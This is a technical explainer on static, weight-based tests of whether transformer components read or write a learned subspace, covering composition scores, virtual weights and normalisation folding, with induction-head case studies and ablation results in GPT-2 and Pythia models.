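# Testing from the weights whether a transformer reads and writes a learned subspace

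## How weights show which components read or write a subspace

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computation inside such networks, often report that a direction in these vectors carries a concept, such as whether a film review is favourable. They usually find the direction by training a classifier, a vector that changes the model's behaviour, or an intervention on the model's internal state. A direction found this way, or the span of a few of them, is a learned subspace. The training leaves open whether earlier parts of the network write a signal into that subspace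 and whether later parts read it.

Researchers usually test whether a component reads or writes a subspace by intervening on the network and measuring how the output changes. Patching replaces part of an internal state with the value it takes on another input, and ablation removes that part. A static test uses the network's weights, and at most a record of its internal states on ordinary inputs, without intervening. Static tests cover every component at once and don't require choosing a task, but it is less clear how far to trust them. That depends first on what each test measures.

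### The residual stream, its writers and its readers

Most static tests rest on a description of the transformer by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the network keeps one running vector, the residual stream. The token's embedding starts it off. Every attention head and every MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons) then computes something from the current vector and adds its result. At any depth the stream is therefore exactly a sum:

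x = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the residual stream x has d = 768 coordinates, and 144 heads in twelve layers add to it. A component that adds to the stream is a writer, and a later component that takes input from it is a reader. A writer adds to the stream through a fixed output matrix W, and a reader takes input through a fixed input matrix R, so it receives Rx.

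Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it together with every matrix that touches it would not change the model's behavior. A test of reading and writing should therefore depend only on the angles between directions and on how strongly a matrix amplifies them.

An attention head moves information between token positions using four matrices. W_Q and W_K turn the stream at two positions into a query and a key, whose product sets how much the first position attends to the second. W_V extracts what the head carries over, and W_O writes it back. These matrices affect the rest of the network only through two products. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, gives the attention score x_iᵀW_QK x_j between positions i and j. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, maps the stream at the attended position to what the head adds at the attending one. A head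 therefore writes through W = W_OV and reads in three ways: through its keys (R = W_QK), its queries (R = W_QKᵀ) and its values (R = W_OV). Elhage and colleagues call the corresponding links between two heads K-, Q- and V-composition.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) explains why to use R = W_QK for the keys instead of W_K alone. A key direction that no query matches contributes nothing to the attention score. W_QK gives such a direction a gain near zero, whereas W_K alone would count it in full.

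An MLP layer multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by an output matrix. Each neuron therefore reads along one direction r and writes along one direction w. The embedding matrices only write to the stream, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into logits, only reads from it.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of components that read from it and write to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The components therefore cannot all use separate directions, and almost any subspace will overlap a little with almost any weight matrix. An overlap is informative only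 when compared with its chance level, the value expected if the subspace and the matrix were oriented at random to each other.

### How training finds a subspace

Let V be a d × k matrix whose orthonormal columns span the learned subspace. The part of a state h that lies in the subspace is VVᵀh, and its coordinates there are the k entries of Vᵀh.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, say singular or plural, from the hidden state; its weight vector gives a direction. A steering vector is a fixed vector that someone adds to the hidden state to push the model's behaviour one way. It may come from the difference between the average states of two classes of input, or from training. Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) generalises steering. *ReFT* (2024) introduced it as a cheap replacement for ordinary fine-tuning: the model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only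 an edit of the state, which in the present notation is

h → h + V(Bh + c − Vᵀh)

A LoReFT edit replaces the coordinates Vᵀh with Bh + c, where B is a trained k × d matrix and c is a trained offset. This gives two subspaces to inspect, one for the edit's input and one for its output. Later components receive the change along the columns of V, but its size depends on what earlier components have written along the rows of B. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts about d trained parameters for a steering vector and about 2kd for a rank-k edit.

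Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of a state to patch. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network implements. Their first task is to decide, for four objects, whether the first pair matches in the same way as the second: (w = x) = (y = z). The hypothesis is that the network computes "w equals x" as an intermediate step. One runs the network on a base input and a source input, with states h_b and h_s, and continues the base run from the patched state

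h_b + VVᵀ(h_s − h_b)

If the subspace holds the answer to "w equals x", the output should match what the algorithm gives when only that answer comes from the source input. Gradient descent adjusts V to make this happen as often as possible, with the network's weights frozen. In a small feed-forward network, the patched outputs agreed with the algorithm in up to 100% of cases, against 60% for the best alignment found by searching over groups of individual neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method's general assumption that the state divides into orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a remainder that has no effect on behaviour. Examining the network's weights is an independent way to look for evidence of this structure.

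### Why a trained effect does not settle the matter

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) distinguishes probes, which are fitted to the model's states, from DAS, which is fitted to the effect of the intervention. Because a probe's training doesn't use the model's output, the probe can classify perfectly along a direction that no later component reads.

Steering vectors and LoReFT change the output, so something downstream must respond to them. But they are trained to have that effect, and training can produce values that never otherwise occur in the subspace. With LoReFT edits that used 0.0039% as many parameters as the model, Meta's language model Llama-2 7B reached a win rate of 85.6% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 80.9% for full fine-tuning. The LoReFT paper says this power may come from new causal pathways or from a change in the strength of existing ones.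 The unedited model may therefore write almost nothing to a subspace even when edits there have a large effect.

DAS is more constrained, since the coordinates it transplants come from a real run, but it can still succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran it on randomly initialised networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. DAS gained nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because such a large layer contains many random mechanisms to search through. They take these results as reassurance that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for networks of ordinary proportions, but in a wide enough layer a trained subspace can control the output of a network that does not perform the computation.

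The size of the effect is also an unreliable guide. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with patching the whole state, which involves no training. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from one that rewards ever larger effects to one that targets the effect the network itself produces. How strongly a learned subspace acts therefore depends partly on the training objective. A subspace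 may also be dormant, meaning that it could change the output but hardly does at the values it takes on ordinary inputs, or causally disconnected, meaning that it has no influence at any value.

### The checks and their chance levels

The weights do not depend on how V was trained, so comparing V with them can add information. In the table, ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), P is the projection onto the row space of R (the input directions to which R responds), and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states on ordinary inputs.

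| Check | Formula | Chance level | What it can show at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-space overlap | ‖PV‖² / k | rank(R) / d | The reader is able to respond to the subspace |
| Gain-weighted overlap, reading | ‖RV‖² / ‖R‖² | k / d | A possible channel from the subspace to the reader |
| Gain-weighted overlap, writing | ‖VᵀW‖² / ‖W‖² | k / d | A possible channel from the writer to the subspace |
| Composition score C | ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖) | C² = 1 / d | A possible channel between writer and reader |
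| Virtual weight | RW; for two neurons, r·w | mean 0, standard deviation ‖r‖‖w‖/√d | The sign and size of a direct connection |
| Variance share | tr(VᵀΣV) / tr Σ | k / d on average, a poor guide | A signal present in the subspace |

Row-space overlap is the share of the subspace's squared length that lies in the row space of the reader's matrix R. Directions orthogonal to the row space form the null space, which R maps to zero. An overlap of 0 therefore means that R will not pass on the subspace's value, whatever it is. An overlap of 1 establishes very little, because the measure ignores how strongly the reader responds.

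Gain-weighted overlap accounts for how strongly a component reads or writes each direction. It is the share of the reader's or writer's total squared weight that falls on the subspace. Wang uses the one-direction version to rank directions of the residual stream by how much all of a model's heads and embedding matrices use them.

If V spans a random subspace, all directions are equally likely, so the projection VVᵀ is on average k/d times the identity matrix. Substituting that average into ‖RV‖² gives a chance level of (k/d)‖R‖², and the same step gives rank(R)/d for the row-space version.

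A four-dimensional example shows how much the two overlaps can differ. Let the reader R have the rows (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0), and let the learned direction be v = (0, 1, 0, 0). The first two axes span the row space of R, so v lies inside it and the row-space overlap is 1, against a chance level of 2/4 = 0.5. But Rv = (0, 0.1), with squared length 0.01, while the squared entries of R sum to 9.01. The gain-weighted overlap is therefore 0.01/9.01, or about 0.001, which is less than a two-hundredth of its chance level of 0.25.

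### When a yes-or-no test has force

Whether row-space overlap can tell anybody anything depends on the shape of the matrix, and GPT-2 small has matrices of very different shapes.

The query matrix of one head has 64 rows of 768 numbers, so it responds to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction has an average overlap of 64/768, or 0.083, with the matrix's row space, so an overlap of 0.9 for a learned direction would be remarkable. A direction with an overlap of 0 would not affect that head's queries. Overlap is much less informative for a whole layer, because twelve heads of 64 dimensions each can together cover all 768.

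The input matrix of an MLP layer is 3,072 × 768. If it has full rank, its row space is the entire residual stream, and the row-space overlap is 1 for every direction, learned or random. An overlap of 1 is therefore no evidence that the layer reads a learned subspace. The same is true of the unembedding, which has tens of thousands of rows, if it has full rank. Only a gain-weighted measure can distinguish between directions for these components.

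If the learned direction lies among the 3,072 neuron activations inside the MLP layer, rather than in the residual stream, the matrix that reads it is the layer's output matrix, which is 768 × 3,072. This matrix has rank at most 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, and the chance level is at most 768/3,072 = 0.25. The neurons affect the rest of the network only through this matrix, so a direction in its null space has no effect, which makes a yes-or-no test informative here.

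All of these counts depend on a cut-off below which a singular value (a matrix's gain along one of its principal directions) is treated as zero. Wang notes that in trained weights all 64 of a head's singular values are numerically above zero, yet the effective rank is often far smaller. A different cut-off can therefore change whether a component is found to read or write the subspace.

### Composition scores and virtual weights

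The overlaps compare a matrix with a subspace that somebody has already chosen. A composition score compares a writer with a reader directly and needs no V. Elhage and colleagues devised it for pairs of heads; Wang, who calls it the coupling coefficient, extended it to neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. He also gives it a useful geometric reading:

C² = Σ p_i q_j cos²θ_ij

Here p_i is the share of the reader's squared weight on its i-th principal input direction, q_j is the share of the writer's squared weight on its j-th principal output direction, and θ_ij is the angle between those two directions. The score is high only if the reader's strong input directions line up with the writer's strong output directions. For two neurons, it reduces to the absolute cosine between w and r. If V replaces the writer, C² equals the gain-weighted overlap divided by k.

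Wang proves that C² averages exactly 1/d when one side's orientation is random, whatever the singular values. At d = 768, the typical C is therefore about 0.036. Earlier, Elhage and colleagues subtracted an empirical estimate for random matrices of the same shape. Wang's result gives the mean without simulation.

C reaches 1 only when both components are rank one and perfectly aligned, so a low score can still reflect a close match. If a reader and a writer each have 64 equal singular values and occupy exactly the same 64 dimensions, C² is 1/64, so C is only 0.125 despite the perfect match. If both matrices are the identity, C² is 1/d, which is the chance level, because C measures only selective alignment and this pair communicates equally well over every direction.

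How far C² scatters around 1/d by chance depends on the same weight shares. Wang's variance formula simplifies to

Var(C²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σp_i² − 1/d) × (Σq_j² − 1/d)

For two neurons, both sums equal 1 and the cosine varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.036. GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs of a writing neuron and a reading neuron, and Wang calculates that chance would put about 14 of them above 0.2. For the idealised head with 64 equal singular values, the sums are 1/64 and C² varies around 1/768 by only about 2%. A head pair may therefore lie many standard deviations from chance even if its score is barely different from 0.036. Because statistical distance from chance is easy to find in trained networks, Wang selects connections by comparing each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind.

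Elhage and colleagues multiply a later layer's input matrix R by an earlier layer's output matrix W and treat the product RW as "virtual weights" that connect the two layers directly, however many layers lie between. For two neurons, the virtual weight is r·w, the dot product of the later neuron's input weights r and the earlier neuron's output weights w. If the earlier neuron's activation rises by one unit, the later neuron's input changes by r·w along the direct path, before normalisation. Similarly, W_U w, where W_U is the unembedding, gives a neuron's direct effect on each logit. For a learned subspace, RVVᵀW gives the part of the connection that runs through the subspace.

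Unlike the composition score C, a virtual weight keeps its sign and scale. In the four-dimensional example, an added neuron that writes along (0, 5, 0, 0) has virtual weights of (0, 0.5) into the reader. A neuron ten times as strong, writing along (0, 50, 0, 0), has virtual weights of (0, 5). C is 0.033 for both, against a chance level of 0.5, because it divides out the writer's strength.

Both measures show only potential connections. Wang lists this as the first limitation of his own map, which shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". A head computes its attention pattern separately for each input, and if it doesn't attend to the position that holds the signal, it won't move the signal, however well its OV matrix is aligned. A neuron's input may fall in the flat part of its nonlinear function, where the signal barely changes its output. Another component may also erase the signal before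 it arrives; Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in neurons whose writing direction is nearly the opposite of their reading direction. A low virtual weight doesn't rule out influence either, because one component can affect another through an MLP layer between them, and a product of matrices can't represent that layer's nonlinearity.

### Folding normalisation into the weights

Readers do not in fact receive the raw stream. GPT-2 normalises it first, and a static test on the unadjusted matrices uses the wrong R. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ(x), multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β:

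LN(x) = (1/σ(x)) · diag(γ) · (I − 11ᵀ/d) · x + β

Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are the same linear operations for every input, so we can multiply them into the reader's matrix R. The adjusted reader is R diag(γ)(I − 11ᵀ/d), where 1 is the vector of all ones. The offset becomes part of the reader's bias and doesn't affect the scores.

The adjustment can reverse the conclusion about whether a component reads a subspace. In the four-dimensional example, if the gain γ is 30 on the second coordinate and 1 on the others, and we ignore mean subtraction, the second row of R becomes (0, 3, 0, 0). The gain-weighted overlap of v then rises from 0.001 to 0.5, twice the chance level. Subtracting the mean has a smaller effect. It removes the all-ones direction from every reader, so even a full-rank MLP input matrix responds to only 767 of the 768 dimensions after absorbing the normalisation.

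The factor 1/σ(x) can't be folded into the weights, because σ depends on the input. At a given position, it multiplies everything a reader receives by the same number. Wang concludes that the ranking of connections into one reader survives, but that the strength of a path through several layers picks up a new uncertain factor at each step. Elhage and colleagues warn against comparing paths through different sets of layers for the same reason. Another gap is that a component can change σ(x), and so rescale everything a reader receives, without writing in any direction the reader is sensitive to. This matters particularly for the unembedding.

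### Variance on ordinary inputs

The last static check uses activations. We run the model on ordinary text, collect the hidden states at some layer, and compute the share of their total variance that lies in the learned subspace, tr(VᵀΣV)/tr Σ. If the share is zero, the hidden states have the same projection onto the subspace for every input in the sample, so the projection can't distinguish those inputs. A substantial share means the projection varies, but it doesn't show which components produced the variation or whether any later component responds to it. The share also depends on the sample. For example, a direction that matters only in legal texts will show little variance on film reviews.

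A random subspace has an average share of k/d here too, but k/d is a poor baseline because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. In GPT-2, for example, coordinates 447 and 138 are outlier dimensions, with far larger activations than is typical. Suppose that one of 768 coordinates holds 90% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. The average share for a random direction is 1/768, or 0.0013. A direction orthogonal to the outlier has a share of 0.00013, a tenth of the average, although it varies as much as every other direction orthogonal to the outlier. A direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with the outlier has a share of 0.0091, seven times the average, and nearly all of that variance comes from the outlier. Neither ratio has anything to do with the concept that V is supposed to carry. Wang similarly warns that using random rotations as a baseline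 for embedding matrices, whose weight is also uneven, makes too many connections look significant.

A better baseline accounts for the uneven spread of variance. One can repeat the training that produced V on the same states with shuffled labels, then measure how much variance the resulting meaningless directions capture. This checks whether the training procedure alone could explain the share of variance that V captures. One can also remove the outlier coordinates from both V and Σ and recompute the share, to check whether it depends on a few dominant coordinates. A result that passes only one of these checks is suspect.

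Variance can also correct a conclusion drawn from the weights. In the earlier example, the reader has gains of 3 and 0.1 without the normalisation. If the stream has a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 60 along the second, the reader receives a signal of size 3 from the first axis and 6 from the second, even though the second has a gain-weighted overlap of only 0.001. A low overlap alone therefore does not prove that the subspace has little effect on the reader, because a weak gain on a large signal can deliver more than a strong gain on a small one.

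## Induction heads, from two-layer models to whole-network maps

In induction, a model copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, a model capable of induction raises the probability of "Dursley". The attention heads responsible are called induction heads. They also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where word associations don't help, so researchers can measure induction separately from the model's other knowledge. The mechanism depends on one head writing a signal that a later head reads, so it is a natural first case for comparing static tests with ablation.

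### The two-head circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that a head computes each attention score from only two positions, the one that attends and the one it might attend to. Suppose the text is A B … A. The second A should attend to B, because B is the token to copy. But the embedding of B contains no information about the A before it, so a head that reads only the embeddings has no basis for matching B to the second A.

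A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. It attends from every position to the one before it, and at B it adds a vector that encodes A. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. The key at B encodes the preceding A, so it matches the query. The induction head then copies information about B to the current position and raises B's logit.

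K-composition links the two heads: the induction head's QK matrix reads what the previous-token head's OV matrix writes. If this account is right, the two matrices should have a composition score above chance.

### Composition scores in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues looked for this link in a two-layer attention-only model. They computed Q-, K- and V-composition scores for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head and subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs scored well below the random matrices. The exceptions in their original diagram all involved K-composition with a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that read from it were induction heads.

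The diagram was partly wrong. The team later found that, because of a bug, its linear algebra library had computed a different quantity, which measures how far a second-layer head builds its query from the subspace that the first-layer head writes to. This quantity responds strongly to induction and filters out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still showed the K-composition with the previous-token head, but this link stood out less because there was more composition elsewhere. For example, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

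A composition score is a norm and has no sign, so it can't show what the link does. A circuit that makes tokens attend to their own earlier copies could have the same score as one that makes them avoid those copies. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied out two paths, using only the weights, and examined the eigenvalues of the resulting matrices. The first path runs from the token embeddings, through the previous-token head, to the induction head's attention score. Its eigenvalues were mostly positive, so on average a token matches itself. The second runs from the attended token to the logits, and its eigenvalues were also mostly positive, as copying requires.

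Their V-composition scores were low, which suggested that second-layer heads rarely pass on content that a first-layer head has already moved. They tested this with an ablation. They recorded the attention patterns from a normal run, then reran the model with those patterns fixed and replaced each head's output with what it computes from the embeddings alone. This removes every path through the OV matrices of two heads. The loss barely changed, so both the scores and the ablation indicated that V-composition mattered little. The ablation doesn't test K-composition, which acts through the attention patterns they had fixed.

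*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested both links by ablation in another two-layer model. The experimenters removed the outputs of first-layer heads while preserving either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors. Removing heads 1, 2 and 5 had little effect when the patterns were preserved, so these heads mainly influence where the induction heads attend. The other first-layer heads mainly influenced the values, through V-composition. The weak V-composition that Elhage and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of induction circuits. For such questions, the paper recommends ablating activations rather than computing composition scores.

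Ablation results are harder to interpret once a model contains MLP layers. In an attention-only model with fixed attention patterns, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads, apart from the normalisation factor, so removing a head measures its contribution fairly directly. But *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that an MLP layer may rely on two heads and still work reasonably well with either one. Removing one head at a time would then make both look unimportant.

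### A toy model with fully readable weights

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer whose circuit can be described completely from its weights. The model has one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Its input is a list of item–label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, and it has to predict that item's label. There are 32 possible tokens and 32 positions.

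Everything in the residual stream must come from these 64 embeddings, so only four subspaces can ever carry a signal:

- the token and position embeddings themselves
- what the first head writes after reading those embeddings
- what the second head writes after reading the embeddings directly
- what the second head writes after reading the first head's output

Each subspace has one direction for every token and every position, so Muşat and colleagues could replace the arbitrary coordinates of the weight matrices with tokens and positions. For instance, multiplying the first layer's key and query matrices by two position embeddings gives the attention score between those positions.

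The circuit is visible in these coordinates. The first layer's large entries lie just off the diagonal of the position-to-position block, so each position attends to the one before it. The second layer's large entries match the query token with the token the first head retrieved. The output layer turns the token retrieved by the second head into the prediction. The coordinates cover every possible input, so no further data could reveal a hidden part of the computation.

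Muşat and colleagues then analysed a simplified architecture that concatenates the outputs of successive layers instead of adding them. It has 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of an item or label. They proved that training can change these weights along only 19 dimensions if all weights start at zero, each training step uses the average over the whole data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction. In their experiments, three of the 19 grew large, one for each step of the induction circuit, and the other 16 had small final values. When they let only the three change during training, the loss fell in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so the other 16 were unnecessary.

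The weights are easy to interpret here because the components write to separate subspaces and every possible input is known. In a language model, components must share directions, so one has to decide how much overlap counts as a connection.

### Every head pair against chance

Wang computed composition scores for all pairs of writers and readers in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, all four from the research group EleutherAI. The exact mean and variance of C² under random orientation give each pair a standardised score:

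z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var(C²)

A score of z = 2 means C² is two standard deviations above the value expected under random orientation. On GPT-2 small, 500 random rotations matched the formula's shares of pairs above and below chance to within a tenth of a percentage point.

A connection can have a large z and still be weak. In GPT-2 small, the median z among K-composition pairs with z of at least 2 is 16. For the previous section's idealised heads with 64 equal singular values, z = 16 corresponds to C = 0.042, compared with 0.036 at chance.

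The table gives the share of head pairs with z ≥ 2, followed by the share with z ≤ −2.

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
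| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In each model, 70% to 89% of head pairs lie at least two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. Pairs below chance use subspaces closer to orthogonal than random ones. They make up at least half of the V-composition pairs in every model, which is consistent with the weak V-composition in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. Wang leaves open why this happens.

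Training produces these deviations. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% of pairs deviated on either side, about what a normal distribution would give. After 1,000 training steps, 61–84% of the K- and Q-composition pairs in Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B were above chance and none were below. Pairs below chance appeared in these two channels between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

In GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs have z ≥ 2, averaged over the three channels, so beating chance is common among trained heads. This complicates testing a learned subspace against random orientation. One possible reason for the high rate is that many heads favour the same few directions. A learned subspace near those directions would then overlap with many heads by more than chance, even if it had no particular connection to any of them.

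### Choosing connections among trained pairs

Wang therefore uses a second baseline, taken from the trained scores themselves. He groups candidate connections by type and by the number of layers between writer and reader. All K-composition pairs three layers apart, for example, form one group. Within a group, each pair's score becomes

z_e = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the group's median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The ordinary standard deviation would work badly here, because a few very strong connections can inflate it by up to five times. Using it would have removed 61% of the connections that Wang selected.

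He then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives to 5%. In GPT-2 small this selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate head-to-head connections, or 3.7%. Many are between distant layers. Of the head pairs one layer apart, 6.4% have a selected connection, compared with 11–14% of pairs at least seven layers apart. A search for the readers of a learned subspace should therefore extend beyond the next layer or two.

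The method assumes that real connections are rare, so that the middle of each group shows what unconnected pairs look like. If most pairs in a group communicated, they would raise the median and make one another harder to detect. Wang avoids using the method on the embedding matrix because nearly every head reads from it. The 5% limit restricts how many typical pairs pass as exceptional ones, but it doesn't imply that the other 95% carry a signal on any input.

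The selected connections recover the induction circuit. Wang identified five induction heads in GPT-2 small by their attention on repeated random tokens. L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero), a known previous-token head, has the strongest K-composition connection into each of them. A clustering algorithm divides the graph of connections into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, and one community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads. The induction heads stayed together in all ten runs with different random seeds. The weights alone determined the communities, but Wang needed the repeated-token test to know which one to associate with induction.

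### Ablating the induction community

To test whether the community performs induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Loss is negative log-probability, measured in nats (natural-log units). GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. He ablated each head by fixing the content it moves at its average value, so its output no longer depended on the input. For each ablation, he also ablated five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

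| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Gain destroyed | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| L4H11 alone | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Remaining community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the remaining heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing the whole community almost eliminates induction but raises the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats. This is good evidence that the clustering found a functional group, including members that the behavioural test missed.

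L4H11 has the strongest K-composition with every induction head, yet removing it eliminates only 1.9% of the gain. Removing the other 24 heads eliminates 13.5%, which is within the range of the random sets, one of which eliminated 36.1%. But removing L4H11 and the 24 together eliminates 72.9%, far more than the sum of the two separate effects. Some of those 24 heads can evidently perform much of L4H11's function when it is removed. Ablating L4H11 alone would therefore have made its high composition score look like a false positive.

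*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a related experiment that removed all the strongly selective previous-token heads at once. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero, compared with 2.20% when random heads were removed. These drops are consistent with the redundancy explanation, but the starting accuracies were so low that they had little room to fall. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also lowered it, to 1.30%, so the effect is much less specific to previous-token heads.

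The evidence for the communities is mixed across Wang's other models. It is very clear in GPT-2 medium, where the community of 47 heads accounts for 93.4% of the gain, the five strongest induction heads for only 4.7%, and random sets for 2.0%. In Pythia-160m the community accounts for 86.2%, compared with 27.4% for random sets with matched layers. In GPT-2 large the community contains 184 of 720 heads, and removing random sets of that size destroys 20–24% of the gain.

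The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which left Wang too few other heads in the same layers for a separate control. The layer-matched sets therefore reused 222 of the community's heads. Ablating these sets removed 90.5% of the gain, compared with 97.1% for the community and 2.9% for sets of equal size drawn only from outside it. Induction in this model clearly depends on heads inside the community, but the experiment can't show that the community's boundary is in the right place. Wang also did not ablate the other communities, which would have been a stricter test than ablating random heads.

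### Connections between neurons

For two neurons, C is an absolute cosine. By chance, about 14 pairs in GPT-2 small would score above 0.2, but Wang found 140,927, including 2,066 that score at least 0.5. The test can show that a neuron pair scores far above chance but not far below it, because C² can't fall below zero, which for neurons is only 0.7 standard deviations below the mean.

On ordinary text, the activations of the pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This correlation could arise because the earlier neuron drives the later one, or because both read similar directions from the stream, even if neither affects the other. Intervening on the earlier neuron would distinguish the two explanations.

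Wang ablated neurons that write to induction heads, ranking them by the sum of their squared composition scores with the five induction heads over the K, Q and V channels. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top 100 neurons had almost no effect. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5% of the induction gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer removed a median of 0.1% of the gain and a maximum of 0.9%. In Pythia-160m, ablating the top 1,000 removed 37.1% of the gain, against 5.1% for random sets, but raised text loss by 1.42 nats.

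The GPT-2 result is one of the better arguments for static tests here. Once the target heads were known, the ranking used only weights, and it identified neurons with a much larger effect than others in the same layers. But the individual links can be weak, since the effect appears only when hundreds of neurons are removed together. Induction heads are an unfavourable target for such a test because most of the five are among the heads in their layers that read least from neurons.

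### A two-dimensional subspace from pooled weights

So far the question has been which components connect with each other. Wang also used the weights to look for directions that the whole network relies on. He takes the gain-weighted overlap of a unit direction v with each matrix X, written with its columns in the residual stream, and adds it up over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, together with the embedding, position and unembedding matrices:

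Σ_X ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖² = vᵀSv, where S = Σ_X XXᵀ / ‖X‖²

Dividing by ‖X‖² gives each matrix equal weight. The directions with the highest total overlap are the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. This is the same calculation as in principal component analysis (PCA), applied to weights instead of activations. One drawback is that S uses each head's key matrix alone, while the map uses W_QK, so S also counts key directions that no query matches.

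Wang keeps the ten leading eigenvectors and selects two of them by the ratio of their overlap with the position matrix to their overlap with the token embedding. Induction depends on token order, so he looks for directions that carry position and little content. In GPT-2, the position matrix is the model's matrix of position embeddings. Pythia has no such matrix because it encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so Wang runs the model on 32 sequences of random tokens and averages the middle layer's states at each position. The selection in Pythia therefore depends partly on activations.

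He deletes the plane spanned by the two directions by replacing the stream x with x − VVᵀx before every layer and before the unembedding. The table compares this with deleting the top two principal components of activations on ordinary text, the top two principal components of the position matrix, or a random plane. Each cell gives the share of the induction gain destroyed, then the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

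| Model | Pooled weights, selected by position | Activation PCA | Position PCA | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 31.3% / 0.4 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 2.3% / 0.1 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 2.0% / 0.0 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 32.1% / 4.2 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
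| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 87.9% / 6.5 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 68.1% / 9.3 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

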